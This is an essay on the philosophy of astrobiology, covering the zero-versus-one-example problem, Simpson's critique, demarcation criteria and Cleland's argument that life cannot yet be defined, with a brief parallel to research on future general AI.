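# Astrobiology as a science with one example of life or none, and what that implies for research on future AI

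## What astrobiology studies and how many examples it has

Astrobiology is the study of life in the universe: how it began, how it evolves, where it exists and what will become of it. Jeancolas, Gillen and colleagues give this as the usual definition in *Breakthrough results in astrobiology*. NASA, the field's main funder, frames it as three questions: how life begins and evolves, whether life exists elsewhere, and what future life has on Earth and beyond. Astronomers, chemists, geologists and biologists work on these questions, and much of their research concerns the Earth.

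Some astrobiologists study how life starts. In 1953 Stanley Miller, a graduate student at the University of Chicago, and his adviser Harold Urey mixed the gases they thought the young Earth's atmosphere had contained and ran electric sparks through them. Within a few days they had amino acids, the small molecules that cells link together into proteins. According to *The Living Universe* (Dick and Strick, 2004), a history of NASA's part in astrobiology, the result astonished scientists around the world, including Miller and Urey. But amino acids are far simpler than a cell, and nobody has yet made a living thing entirely from non-living ingredients. Jeancolas and colleagues acknowledge that how life began on Earth may remain a complete mystery.

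Others look for the limits of life on Earth. Microbes live in hot springs, in brine and in rock kilometres down, and the most heat-tolerant known strain grows at about 122 °C under enough pressure to keep water liquid. The Atacama desert in Chile is dry enough to be a fair stand-in for Mars. Researchers there wear clean suits and use sterile tools to avoid contaminating the soil with their own bacteria, according to NASA's *Life, Here and Beyond*. Knowing where organisms can no longer survive helps astrobiologists decide which other places to call habitable.

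"Habitable" means only that a place could support life. The rovers Curiosity and Perseverance have established that ancient Mars was habitable for microbes, with the right chemicals, a source of energy, and water that probably lay on the surface for millions of years. No one yet knows whether anything lived in that water. For planets around other stars, or exoplanets, astronomers use a much cruder test. They check whether the planet is in the habitable zone, the range of distances from a star at which a planet's surface could hold liquid water at least some of the time.

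Central Florida Public Media's *Search and confirm* (2026) describes three searches for life beyond Earth. Astronomers look for chemical signs of life in the atmospheres of exoplanets, planetary scientists look for physical traces on nearer worlds, and a smaller group scans the sky for evidence of alien technology. The first two groups hope to find a biosignature, an observation for which life is a possible explanation but which doesn't prove life by itself. On Mars, Perseverance has collected rock samples that may contain biosignatures. NASA's Europa Clipper will reach Jupiter in April 2030 to study Europa, a moon that probably has an ocean under its ice. According to National Geographic's *Where might we find life in our solar system?* (2026), it will investigate the thickness of the ice shell and its interaction with the ocean, as well as the moon's composition and geology. This will help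 scientists assess whether Europa could support life, but not establish whether it does. Astronomers knew of no exoplanets before the 1990s. By 2025 they had confirmed more than 6,000, according to NASA's *Are we alone?*, including dozens that are roughly the size of Earth and in the habitable zone.

Jeancolas and colleagues point out that some questions within astrobiology's scope are now well settled, such as what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, which killed all the dinosaurs except birds. Biologists, chemists and geologists could have worked on many of these subjects without using the word "astrobiology", as critics have said. *Frontier or fiction* (Lazcano and Hand, 2012) discusses the charge that the name is a fashionable label for existing fields.

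### From exobiology to astrobiology

The field's older name is exobiology, which covered only life beyond Earth. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg coined the term soon after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Launching a New Science*, his main concern was that a spacecraft might carry microbes from Earth to a planet that had its own life, or bring back a pathogen to which nobody was immune. He also sought and won a place for biologists in the space programme and a share of its money.

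NASA made its first exobiology award in 1959, to Wolf Vishniac, for a life detector called the Wolf Trap. The agency's own accounts date the Exobiology Program to either 1960 (in *The Origin of a Science*, 2010) or 1970, but the work was certainly under way in the early 1960s. Its main project was Viking, a pair of landers that cost about a billion dollars and reached Mars in 1976 with instruments for detecting life in the soil. The results were inconclusive, and according to Dick and Strick, exobiology then stagnated. Biologists, including the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson in 1964, had complained almost from the start that it was a science without a subject.

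In March 1995, during a reorganisation, Wesley Huntress, who ran space science at NASA, suggested the name "astrobiology" at a meeting about giving biology a larger role in space exploration. Scientists had used the word occasionally since the 1950s. Announcements in 1996 happened to strengthen the case for his proposal. The NASA Astrobiology Institute's *NAI History* lists images from the Galileo spacecraft that suggested liquid water under Europa's crust, possible microscopic fossils in a meteorite from Mars (a claim that most specialists later rejected), and several new exoplanets. NASA held its first astrobiology workshop that September. In 1998 it opened the Astrobiology Institute, choosing eleven teams from fifty-two proposals and letting their members stay at their home institutions. That December it adopted a roadmap with ten scientific goals. The Institute closed at the end of 2019,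 when NASA moved to a looser system of research networks.

The titles of those first eleven projects reflect the change from exobiology to astrobiology. Harvard's was "The Planetary Context of Biological Evolution". The Marine Biological Laboratory at Woods Hole proposed to study the evolution of complex systems in simple organisms, and the Scripps Research Institute had a project on self-producing molecules. None of these three required extraterrestrial life. By including life on Earth, astrobiology gained one confirmed example of its subject, which exobiology had lacked. *The epistemological status of Astrobiology* (Campos Quemada, 2017) accordingly treats the complaint that the field has no object of study as aimed at exobiology, which survives as one part of astrobiology.

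### Zero cases and one case

People often speak of astrobiology's shortage of examples as if it were a single problem. There are two, and they come apart.

The N = 0 problem is that nobody has confirmed an instance of the thing under study. Extraterrestrial life is in this position: as of December 2026, no detection of it is confirmed. Origo's *Idegen élet rejtőzhet a Naprendszer legváratlanabb helyein* (2026), a Hungarian survey of unexpected places to look, from the clouds of Venus to Pluto, reached that verdict in November, and so did Hanks (2026) at the end of the month in *Could there be life on icy moons in our solar system*, on Europa. (Some of the scientists in Drake's *Has NASA already found life on Mars?* think their colleagues have been too cautious about the Martian evidence, but a complaint about caution is not a confirmation.)

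The N = 1 problem is that biologists have only one example from which to reason about what life is like anywhere, because all known life descends from one common ancestor. In *Astrobiology and the Transformation of Scientific Epistemology* (2026), Šekrst, a philosopher at the University of Zagreb, starts from the fact that astrobiologists have to investigate life beyond Earth with Earth's biosphere as their only reference point.

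Two imaginary discoveries show the difference. Suppose a lander finds a live microbe on Mars with DNA and exactly the same biochemistry as a microbe on Earth. Rocks do travel between planets (collectors have found pieces of Mars in Antarctica), so the natural explanation would be that the microbe is related to us and that its ancestors travelled from one planet to the other. Biologists would then have a confirmed case of extraterrestrial life but would still know only one family of life. Now suppose a microbiologist finds an organism in mud on Earth that has a different chemistry and shares no ancestor with anything else alive. NASA counts the possibility of such undetected life among the field's open questions. Biologists would then have two examples of life but still no confirmed case of extraterrestrial life.

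So with N = 0 the doubt is whether there is anything to study. With N = 1 there is plenty to study, and the doubt is whether it is representative. I suspect

The concern that Europa may be sterile is an N = 0 worry, while the suspicion that its microbes lack DNA, so a DNA detector would miss them, is an N = 1 worry. A Martian microbe with an independent origin would be both the first known example of extraterrestrial life and the second known origin of life, which is probably why people confuse the two worries.

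### Why all known life counts once

Biologists have named roughly two million species. The case for counting them as one example of life is that they have much in common, and many of the shared features look arbitrary.

Every known cell stores its genes in DNA, copies them into the related molecule RNA, and reads the RNA to build proteins, using a fixed table called the genetic code. RNA has four chemical letters and the cell reads them three at a time, so there are 4³ = 64 possible three-letter codons. Sixty-one each specify one of twenty amino acids, and the other three mark the end of the protein. The table is almost identical in a person, an oak and a gut bacterium. Bacteria given the human gene for insulin can therefore read it correctly, and drug companies have made human insulin this way since the 1980s.

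Chemistry does not force unrelated organisms to use the same codon table, because other tables also work. There are 21⁶⁴, or about 10⁸⁴, ways to assign sixty-four codons to twenty amino acids and a stop signal. That number overstates the odds against coincidence, because the assignments are not random. Similar codons tend to specify similar amino acids, which reduces the effect of copying errors. The few exceptions to the standard table are better evidence. In human mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy, the codon UGA specifies the amino acid tryptophan instead of "stop". The standard table is nearly universal because organisms inherited it, and because a change to any entry would alter many proteins at once, usually for the worse.

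Amino acids are evidence for the same conclusion. Chemists have identified more than seventy kinds in the meteorite that fell at Murchison, Australia, in 1969, but all known cells build their proteins from the same standard twenty, with one or two additions in some organisms. Nineteen of the twenty can exist in two mirror-image forms. Experiments like Miller's produce both in equal amounts, while the protein-building machinery of cells uses the left-handed form. A biochemistry based on right-handed amino acids should work just as well, but no known organism has one.

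Biologists can also compare the sequences of genes that all cells share. The differences form the nested pattern of a family tree, which the microbiologist Carl Woese, with support from NASA's exobiology programme, used to sort life into three domains. The tree's branches meet at the last universal common ancestor (LUCA), the population from which all known life descends. LUCA had ancestors of its own, and very likely neighbours whose descendants died out. Life may even have started several times on the early Earth, but only one family is known to have survived, and any others can't serve as evidence until somebody finds a trace of them.

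Common descent is what spoils the count. Someone who meets two hundred cousins called Kovács has not learned that Kovács is a common surname; the cousins got it from the same grandparents, and the two-hundredth adds nothing to the first. Statisticians have a formula for the general case. If every pair among $n$ observations has the same correlation $\rho$, then for estimating an average they are worth

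$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent observations. For a feature that every species inherited unchanged from LUCA, $\rho$ is 1, and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 1 whether $n$ is two or two million. Finding DNA in yet another beetle says nothing new about whether life on another world would have it. Features that evolved separately in many lineages after LUCA, such as eyes, are a different matter, since there the species really do supply more than one trial (though all the trials took place in organisms with the same basic chemistry). The N = 1 problem bites hardest on the things astrobiologists would most like to know: whether life needs DNA, or proteins, or carbon at all.

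### The question about AI

Research on future artificial intelligence also lacks an agreed example of what it studies. General AI, often called AGI, has roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability, though there is no agreed definition. Superhuman AI exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, so a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify. Researchers already write about how such systems might behave and how people might keep control of them. Šekrst draws a parallel between astrobiology and AI research because in both fields several rival explanations can fit the same observations, but she is discussing AI systems that already exist and that anyone can test. For general and superhuman AI, there is an earlier question of whether anyone can study them before there is an instance that people agree on.

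## Whether a field can be a science before its object is found

*What history tells us X. Fifty years ago*, a history of exobiology's beginnings, contrasts Lederberg's enthusiasm with the hostility of Simpson, Ernst Mayr and most other evolutionary biologists. People still quote the attack Simpson (1964) made in "The Nonprevalence of Humanoids", an article in *Science*. He noted the rise of a new "science" of extraterrestrial life (the quotation marks are his) and found this curious, since the field "has yet to demonstrate that its subject matter exists!"

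### Simpson's argument

That is closer to a jibe than an argument, but it is easy to turn into one:

1. A field is a science only if people know that the thing it studies exists.
2. Nobody knows that extraterrestrial life exists.
3. So exobiology is not yet a science.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and premise 2 is as true now as it was in 1964. Counting life on Earth answers the argument for astrobiology as a whole, but not for the search for life elsewhere. Defending that search as a science requires rejecting premise 1.

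Simpson also objected to the spending. He observed that many of the people discussing this biological subject were not biologists, and that biologists had more to learn from the organisms around them. He called the search a gamble at terrible odds, more of a "wild spree" than a "sober scientific program". He wanted a sum equal to perhaps a tenth of the space programme's stake to go to his own field, the classification and evolution of organisms on Earth.

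Simpson got the terrible odds by multiplying four probabilities. He rated the chance that suitable planets exist as fair, and the chance that life had started on them as far lower but appreciable. He thought the chance that such life had evolved in a predictable way was exceedingly small, and the chance that it had led to humanoids, meaning any organism intelligent enough to communicate with us, was almost negligible. But the last two factors matter only in a search for humanoids, such as SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. The success of a lander that tests soil for microbes depends only on the first two. By Simpson's own estimates, then, a mission like Viking was a much better bet than the article's title suggests.

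Nobody could calculate the second factor in 1964, and nobody can now. In *Ascertaining the Uncertainty in Astrobiology*, a doctoral thesis on decision-making in the field, Gillen (2025) argues that unknown probabilities limit the use of expected-value calculations but do not make rational decisions impossible. The price of the search has no bearing on premise 1, because an experiment that costs too much is still an experiment.

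### Objects that turned up and objects that did not

The premise that a field is not a science until its object is found has strange consequences. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that an unknown planet must be pulling on it, and told the Berlin observatory where to look. Johann Galle found Neptune there on the first night. If the premise were right, Le Verrier's calculation would have become science only that night, and would never have been science if nobody had found the planet.

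Chyba and Hand (2005), in their review *Astrobiology*, make the same point with more recent physics. Even if astrobiology were only the study of extraterrestrial life, they write, Simpson's criticism would be strictly true but seem bizarre to an astronomer or a physicist. Astrophysicists spent decades studying black holes before they had compelling evidence of any. Physicists have also searched for room-temperature superconductors, proton decay, violations of special relativity and the Higgs boson, the particle associated with how other elementary particles get their mass. Chyba and Hand acknowledge that some of these may not exist.

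In 2005 physicists had not yet found the Higgs boson. Peter Higgs and others had proposed it in 1964, the year of Simpson's article, and physicists at CERN announced its discovery in 2012. The neutrino took less time to find. Wolfgang Pauli suggested it in 1930 because electrons from radioactive beta decay carried away less energy than they should have, and he thought an unseen particle might carry the rest. Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected it at a nuclear reactor in 1956. Gravitational waves, ripples in spacetime that Einstein predicted in 1916, were not detected until 2015. Detections are now routine enough that Lintott (2024), in *Black Holes and Bangs*, could open a public lecture with a wave that had crossed the Earth the night before.

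A list of successes proves little, though, because people remember the searches that worked. Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed, by about 43 arcseconds a century on modern figures. In 1859 Le Verrier, who had predicted Neptune, proposed that an unseen body closer to the Sun was responsible. Astronomers named it Vulcan. Several claimed to have seen it, but others watched for its predicted crossings of the Sun and saw nothing. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for Mercury's motion without an extra planet.

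The ether has a similar history. Nineteenth-century physicists thought light waves needed a medium to travel in, and in 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to measure the Earth's motion through it. They found no sign of the motion they expected. After Einstein's special relativity of 1905, physicists no longer needed the ether.

Vulcan and the ether are stronger counterexamples to premise 1 than the Higgs boson is. A defender of the premise could say that the search for the Higgs boson became science once CERN found the particle. But Michelson and Morley were looking for the ether, which does not exist, so premise 1 implies that their experiment, one of the most famous in physics, was never science.

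Simpson didn't keep to the premise. When he wrote, nobody had confirmed a planet around another star, but he judged that there were probably many planetary systems and made them the first step of his calculation. In a footnote he cited the best-known claim, Peter van de Kamp's planet at Barnard's star, which later turned out to be an instrumental error. He thought that observing other planetary systems was far beyond any reasonable extrapolation from the technology of his day. Astronomers confirmed the first planet around a Sun-like star in 1995.

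### What the Higgs boson had that alien life lacks

A defender of Simpson can drop premise 1 and make a more modest argument. Physicists had a well-tested theory, the Standard Model, that predicted the Higgs. It did not give the particle's mass, but for any given mass they could calculate how often collisions would produce the particle and what it would decay into. They also knew that without a Higgs, or something else with the same effect, the equations gave probabilities above 100% for certain collisions at energies their new collider could reach, so they would learn something important whether or not the particle appeared.

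No existing theory of the origin of life lets a chemist work out from a young planet's temperature, minerals and water composition whether the chance of life starting there is nine in ten or one in a trillion. If astronomers examined a hundred promising planets and found them all lifeless, the result would not contradict any established theory.

Pauli and Le Verrier each proposed an unseen object to explain a measurement that didn't fit existing theory. Astrobiology also differs from their work because no current measurement needs alien life to explain it, and people search for alien life because they want to know whether it exists.

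I think the disanalogy is correct but matters less than it first appears to. Chyba and Hand's list includes searches that are plainly science even though they had no well-tested theory behind them. Physicists expected protons to decay because of speculative theories that unified three of the forces of nature, and experiments in the 1980s ruled out the simplest of those theories when they found no decays. Other researchers look for violations of special relativity, even though it is one of the best-tested theories in physics.

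Astrobiologists also have an advantage that physicists searching for the Higgs boson lacked, because they have already seen life and so know that the laws of physics permit it. The search for exoplanets is a closer comparison. Before the 1990s astronomers knew of one planetary system and had reasons to expect others, but could not say how common they were or what they would look like. Few astronomers had expected a planet like 51 Pegasi b, a giant discovered in 1995 that circles its star every 4.2 days. Even this comparison makes astrobiology look somewhat stronger than it is, because astronomers understood how planets form much better than anyone understands how life starts.

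So the missing theory does not make the search unscientific. It does make a failed search much less informative.

### Falsifiability in Europa's ocean

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed that a claim is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because one black swan would refute it. "There is a black swan somewhere" is not, because however many white swans you inspect, there may be a black one you haven't seen.

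A probe that melted through Europa's ice and found only salt water would not refute the claim that there is life in the ocean beneath. Life might exist somewhere the probe missed or too deep for it to reach, or it might have a chemistry the instruments couldn't recognise. Šekrst calls this "unfalsifiability through inaccessibility". In her view, the claim is testable in principle, but we can't get the evidence yet.

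Europa's ocean is finite, so enough probes could in principle examine all of it, including the regions and depths that earlier searches missed. But if life there had an unfamiliar chemistry, probes could test the entire ocean with the wrong instrument and fail to detect it. Better access wouldn't solve this problem, because we have only one example of life to design instruments around.

Compare a narrower claim: "this sample holds more than 100 cells per millilitre". A microbiologist takes a tenth of a millilitre, stains it and counts the cells under a microscope. If cells are scattered at random with an average concentration $c$, the chance of finding none in a volume $v$ is

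$$P(0) = e^{-cv}.$$

With $c = 100$ and $v = 0.1$ this is $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000. If she finds no cells, the claim is refuted as firmly as experimental claims ever are. Somebody could still defend it by blaming the stain. Šekrst discusses this kind of defense, which goes back to the physicist Pierre Duhem's point that a hypothesis is always tested together with assumptions about instruments and much else. But the microbiologist can check whether the stain is to blame by trying it on water with a known number of cells, at least for cells like the ones on Earth.

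Most research on Europa would consist of claims like this one. The big claim sits behind them, and a failed search can still count against it. Suppose you give life in the ocean a probability $p$, and your search would find it with probability $d$ if it were there. After a search that finds nothing, the probability should be

$$P(\text{life} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}.$$

Starting from $p = 0.5$, a search that finds nothing would lower the probability of life to about 1% if it had a 99% chance of detecting life that was there, but only to 47% if it had a 10% chance. Nobody knows this chance, $d$, for Europa, because it depends on where life would be and what it would be made of. A good theory of life would help estimate it.

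Popper's test is a poor guide to whether a field is a science if one applies it to the field's broadest claim. "Neutrinos exist" has the same form as "black swans exist", which no failed search can conclusively refute. Physicists tested it by adding details, such as how often neutrinos from a reactor should strike protons in a tank of water.

### Traces instead of experiments

Falsification also fits some sciences badly because nobody can rerun the events they study. Carol Cleland, a philosopher at the University of Colorado Boulder, discussed these sciences in "Historical science, experimental science, and the scientific method" (2001) and "Methodological and epistemic differences between historical science and experimental science" (2002). An experimenter derives a prediction from one hypothesis and varies the conditions to see whether it holds up. A geologist who wants to know what killed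 the dinosaurs can't do that. On Cleland's account, the geologist collects rival hypotheses that would each explain the known traces, then looks for a "smoking gun", a new trace that one of them explains much better than the others.

The extinction of the dinosaurs, which Jeancolas and colleagues count among astrobiology's settled questions, is the standard example. Geologists had proposed volcanoes, a change in climate and disease, among other causes. In 1980 a team led by Luis and Walter Alvarez reported that a thin layer of clay from the time of the extinction contains far more iridium than ordinary rocks. Iridium is scarce in the Earth's crust but common in many meteorites. Geologists later found quartz grains from the same time with damage that only an enormous shock could produce, and then a crater of the right age in Mexico.

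Cleland also explains that this method should be reliable because events tend to leave many more traces than anyone needs to identify them. If a ball breaks a window, a few of the pieces of glass on the floor are enough to show that it broke. Predicting the break is harder, because a thrown ball doesn't always break a window. Historical scientists reason in the easier direction, from traces back to events, so their lack of experiments is less of a handicap than it seems.

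Campos Quemada reports that Bruce Jakosky, who led an astrobiology team at the University of Colorado, thinks that prediction may fail where a system is too complex, too large or too slow, and that astrobiologists reconstructing what happened are doing historical science. This description fits a search for fossil microbes in a Martian lake bed better than a search for life in Europa's ocean, because a biologist could experiment on anything living there now.

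One objection to Cleland is that a smoking gun can only decide between hypotheses somebody has thought of, and the right explanation may not be among them. Vickers, Cowie and colleagues, in *Confidence of Life Detection*, raise this problem of unconceived alternatives for claims to have found life, but it applies to any reasoning like Cleland's. The problem is tolerable for the extinction of the dinosaurs, because physicists know a good deal about impacts and several independent traces fit one. It is much worse for a strange gas on a distant planet. Chemists have spent two centuries studying reactions under conditions found on Earth, but nobody has a list of what rock, water and starlight can produce elsewhere without life.

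This means that the method gives less confidence when people know less about the alternatives, as is often the case in astrobiology. I don't think it shows that Cleland has misdescribed historical science.

### Astrobiology against the lists of criteria

The demarcation problem is the problem of telling science from non-science or pseudoscience. *Science, Pseudoscience, and the Demarcation Problem* (Bárdos and Tuboly, 2025) describes how Larry Laudan's criticism put the problem out of fashion for decades. Recent authors, it reports, have returned to the problem using several criteria together instead of a single test like Popper's.

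The philosopher Mario Bunge drew up one of the longest lists of criteria for a science in a 1984 magazine essay, now in the archive of the Center for Inquiry. He treats a science as a package of ten components, including a community, a domain of objects, a stock of knowledge and a set of methods, and sets conditions for them. The main conditions are listed below, with how well astrobiology meets each.

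| Bunge's condition | Astrobiology |
|---|---|
| The field changes as a result of inquiry | Passes, as the discovery of exoplanets shows |
| Its researchers have specialised training and exchange information | Passes |
| The surrounding society supports or at least tolerates it | Passes, with NASA as main funder |
| Its objects are real | Passes for microbes on Earth and for exoplanets; disputed for alien life |
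| Its outlook assumes a world that changes according to laws | Passes |
| It draws on sound mathematics and neighbouring sciences | Passes easily |
| It has its own stock of tested results | Passes for habitability and extreme environments; nothing yet on alien organisms |
| It aims to find laws about its objects | Passes as an aim, with no general law of life so far |
| Other people can check its methods | Passes |

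The row about real objects decides whether Simpson has Bunge on his side, so the exact wording matters. Bunge requires the domain to be "composed exclusively of (certified or putatively) real entities", as opposed to "freely floating ideas", and he allows these entities to be "past, present, or future". An entity is putatively real if people suppose it to be real. Alien microbes qualify. If there are any, they are lumps of matter in a particular place, and nobody who looks for them thinks of them as ideas. Simpson would need the condition to say "certified" and stop there. (The word "future" is of no use to alien life, but it would matter to a field whose object nobody has built yet, such as research on future AI.)

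Bunge was stricter in practice. Campos Quemada cites a later book by Bunge and Martin Mahner among the works that call exobiology a science without an object of study, a charge that is hard to derive from the 1984 wording. But that wording needs some limit on which suppositions count, because if "putatively" covered whatever anybody supposes to be real, ghosts would qualify too. A natural limit is that the object should fit with what other sciences have established.

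In a 1978 paper on astrology, Paul Thagard calls a discipline pseudoscientific if it has progressed less than its rivals over a long period and faces many unsolved problems, while its practitioners make little attempt to solve them, ignore rival theories and pick only the evidence that suits them. Astrobiology has many unsolved problems, but its practitioners work on them, and no rival discipline is making faster progress on life elsewhere. The charge of picking evidence is harder to dismiss. Quillette's *Astrobiology* (2023), an opinion piece subtitled "The Rise and Fall of a Nascent Science", accuses the field of premature claims and distorted results.

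Some claims of alien life have been premature, but other scientists usually expose their weaknesses, which is the kind of scrutiny Thagard found missing among astrologers. One recent claim was that the atmosphere of the exoplanet K2-18b contains dimethyl sulfide, a gas that marine organisms make on Earth. Astronomy's *How much evidence do scientists need to claim they’ve found alien life?* points out that the signal reached only three sigma, a level that noise alone would reach about three times in a thousand, and that no independent team had confirmed it.

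Sven Ove Hansson, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science*, applies his criterion to statements instead of fields. A statement is pseudoscientific if it concerns something science deals with, is too unreliable to trust at all, and belongs to a doctrine whose main supporters present it as the most reliable knowledge on the subject. "Alien life may exist in Europa's ocean" doesn't meet this criterion, because nobody presents it as knowledge. "We have found life on K2-18b" would come closer to meeting it if a group kept insisting on the claim after the evidence had been discredited. I find this the most useful approach for astrobiology, since one can reject a bad claim without rejecting the field.

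None of these philosophers supports Simpson's argument. That is only weak support for astrobiology, because philosophers agree far more about which particular cases are pseudoscience than about the general criteria for identifying it, as the encyclopedia entry notes.

### Cosmology and its one universe

Astrobiologists sometimes point to cosmology, which has only one universe to study. *On the parallels between cosmology and astrobiology* (Santos, Alabi and colleagues, 2016) draws a parallel between how cosmology became a science and astrobiology's attempt to become one.

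In the 1950s cosmologists had two main theories. According to the big bang theory, the universe had once been hot and dense and had been expanding ever since. According to the steady-state theory, new matter appeared as the universe expanded, so it had always looked much the same. No one could rerun the universe to test them, but the theories made different predictions about what astronomers should see far away, where light has taken billions of years to arrive. By 1961 Martin Ryle's group in Cambridge had counted more faint radio sources than a steady-state universe should contain. In 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson reported a faint microwave glow from every part of the sky, which the big bang theory explained as heat left over from the early universe. This glow is a very good example of what Cleland calls a smoking gun.

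So people can do science on a single case, provided the case is rich enough in traces. Cosmologists can even calculate what having one universe costs them. They break the microwave glow into patterns of different angular sizes, numbered by $\ell$, with larger numbers for finer patterns. One sky contains only $2\ell + 1$ independent samples of each size, so even a perfect telescope leaves a relative uncertainty of

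$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{2\ell + 1}}$$

in the strength of the pattern that the theory describes. For the broadest pattern they use, $\ell = 2$, that is 63%. For $\ell = 1000$ it is about 3%. Astrobiologists can't do a similar calculation for their one biosphere, because they have no theory of the range of biospheres it came from.

The parallel with cosmology has two limits. Nobody doubts that the universe exists, so cosmology offers some support for a science with one example but not for one with no confirmed example, which was Simpson's complaint. Also, most cosmologists want to understand this universe, whereas astrobiologists want to understand life in general. Šekrst offers a closer comparison, the multiverse, a hypothetical collection of other universes that nobody has observed. She follows the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that a hypothesis can belong in science because it fits into successful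 theories, even if no one can falsify it directly. But many physicists dispute the multiverse's scientific standing, so the comparison does little to strengthen astrobiology's.

### What a field without a confirmed object seems to need

If premise 1 is wrong, it doesn't follow that anything goes. The cases above suggest three conditions that could replace it.

**Researchers must have reason to think the object is possible.** Chyba and Hand write that astrobiology would be impossible if Aristotle had been right that the heavens consist of a different substance from the Earth and obey different laws. Newton showed that the same gravity governs falling objects and orbiting planets. Cecilia Payne showed in her 1925 doctoral thesis that the stars contain much the same elements as the Earth, apart from far more hydrogen and helium. By 2005 astronomers had also identified nearly a hundred carbon-based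 molecules in the gas between the stars. Together with the fact that life started at least once, these findings give good reason to think it could start elsewhere.

Vickers, Gardiner and colleagues, in *Surveys of the scientific community on the existence of extraterrestrial life*, polled researchers in 2024 and found significant consensus that extraterrestrial life is likely to exist. I would not put much weight on this consensus, because the respondents all know the same facts about planets and chemistry, and none of them knows how often life starts.

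A field that has not found its object must still produce results that people can check. Astronomers could have found that planets are rare, and the Mars rovers could have found no sign that water had ever lasted there. What they did find would stand even if there were no life beyond Earth. But such results can accumulate without doing much to answer the main question. The discovery of six thousand exoplanets has greatly improved estimates of the first of Simpson's four probabilities and done almost nothing to improve estimates of the second.

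**Claims must change when the evidence does.** In 2020 astronomers reported phosphine, a gas that microbes produce on Earth, in the clouds of Venus. Others reanalysed the data and suggested that the signal might be sulphur dioxide or an instrumental effect, and a detection that had looked robust became disputed. The community as a whole has to meet this condition, since individuals often don't. Percival Lowell believed in canals on Mars until he died in 1916, well after astronomers with better views of the planet had stopped seeing them.

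The search for Vulcan meets all three conditions. Le Verrier had good reason to expect a planet, because the same reasoning had recently led to the discovery of Neptune. He and his colleagues could calculate when Vulcan should cross the Sun and watch for it. Astronomers gave up the search after 1915.

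## Why Cleland holds that life cannot be defined

Le Verrier could tell other astronomers to look for Vulcan as a small dark disc crossing the face of the Sun. Nobody can give a similar description of life on another world, because biologists don't agree on what life is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Life* estimates that the literature contains perhaps thousands of competing definitions.

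This lack of agreement mattered for the Viking landers in 1976. One experiment wetted Martian soil with a nutrient solution containing radioactive carbon, and radioactive gas came off, as it would if microbes were feeding. Another instrument heated the soil to up to 500 °C and found no organic molecules. Most scientists concluded that an unfamiliar chemical reaction had produced the gas. In *Defining ‘Life’*, Cleland and Chyba (2002) point out that any search for life depends on a definition of life, stated or not. The first experiment relied on a metabolic definition (life takes in food and gives off waste), the second on a biochemical one (life consists of organic molecules). The second instrument was never meant to detect life, but scientists found its result more persuasive. Later work suggested that it could have missed about a million bacterial cells in each gram of soil.

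The obvious lesson is that astrobiologists need a better definition. Cleland thinks they should stop trying to write one.

### Words and natural kinds

Her argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A definition states what a word means.
2. Life is probably a natural kind, a grouping that would exist even if nobody had a word for it.
3. Only a well-tested theory can establish what the members of a natural kind have in common.
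4. Nobody has such a theory of life.
5. So any definition of life offered now is premature.

Definitions work well for words like "bachelor." A bachelor is an unmarried man, and you can check this by thinking about how English speakers use the word, without examining any bachelors. The definition is vague in borderline cases, since people disagree about when a boy becomes a man. But the category exists only because people are interested in marriage, so bachelors have no hidden nature to discover.

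Natural kinds are different because people can use a word competently and still be wrong about the thing. Carvers and jewellers used "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, until chemical analysis and microscopes showed that they were distinct. In the seventeenth century, scholars debated whether bats were birds. They needed to know more about the animals' bodies, because thinking harder about the word "bird" would not have settled the question.

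Premise 4 rests on the N = 1 problem. Cleland argues in *Life without definitions* (2012) that this problem rules out even a tentative general theory of life for now.

Cleland's conclusion has become stronger. In 2002 she and Chyba thought that a future theory might provide a statement about life as precise as "water is H₂O", so they considered definitions merely premature. By 2012 she was arguing that no definition can encapsulate a scientific theory. The second chapter of her 2019 book is titled *Why Life Cannot Be Defined*. Both versions of the argument depend on the history of how people understood water.

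### Water before molecular theory

A seventeenth-century scholar who wanted to define water could only list its observable properties. It is a clear liquid with no smell or taste, it quenches thirst, and it dissolves many things. But alchemists also used the name *aqua fortis*, "strong water", for nitric acid, a clear liquid that dissolves even silver. Ice is water too, although it is solid. People could have kept arguing about which properties were essential.

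Cleland (2022), in *Thoughts on Benner's "Life, the Universe, and the Scientific Method"*, describes how chemists moved beyond defining water by its observable properties. In 1783 Antoine Lavoisier showed that water is a compound, not an element as people had believed since Aristotle. John Dalton later conjectured that its molecule had one atom of hydrogen and one of oxygen. About forty years after Lavoisier's discovery, Jöns Jacob Berzelius established the formula H₂O. The formula depends on a theory of elements and how they combine, so nobody could have reached it by improving a list of water's observable properties. On this analogy, someone who defines life today as whatever eats, grows and reproduces is still listing observable properties.

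The stronger version of the argument is that even "water is H₂O" does not define water. In the purest water at room temperature, about one molecule in 550 million has split into ions at any moment, and many others are loosely joined to their neighbours, so water never consists of H₂O molecules alone. A single H₂O molecule also isn't water in the ordinary sense, because it can't freeze or boil. Chemists have a theory that explains why water expands when it freezes and why it is such a good solvent, and the formula is shorthand for part of that theory.

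This stronger version relies on a very strict standard for what counts as a definition. The statement that water consists mostly of H₂O doesn't meet it, but is still short, true and useful. The 2002 argument doesn't depend on such a strict standard.

The analogy with water is open to dispute. Chemists wanted to know what water was made of, but biologists already know in great detail what living things on Earth are made of and still disagree about what life is. Perhaps life depends on what a system does, whatever it is made of. A theory of life would then look less like a chemical formula, but biologists would still need one, so premise 3 still stands. Cleland (2022), in *Why the term ‘life’ is important to research in astrobiology*, also calls the analogy imperfect, because scientists understand life much less well than water, which further weakens the case for defining life.

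In his 2016 paper "Life is hard", the philosopher Kelly Smith objects that it is unfair to compare today's biologists to alchemists. He prefers to compare them to planetary scientists before the discovery of exoplanets, who already had a concept of a planet that was good enough to find more.

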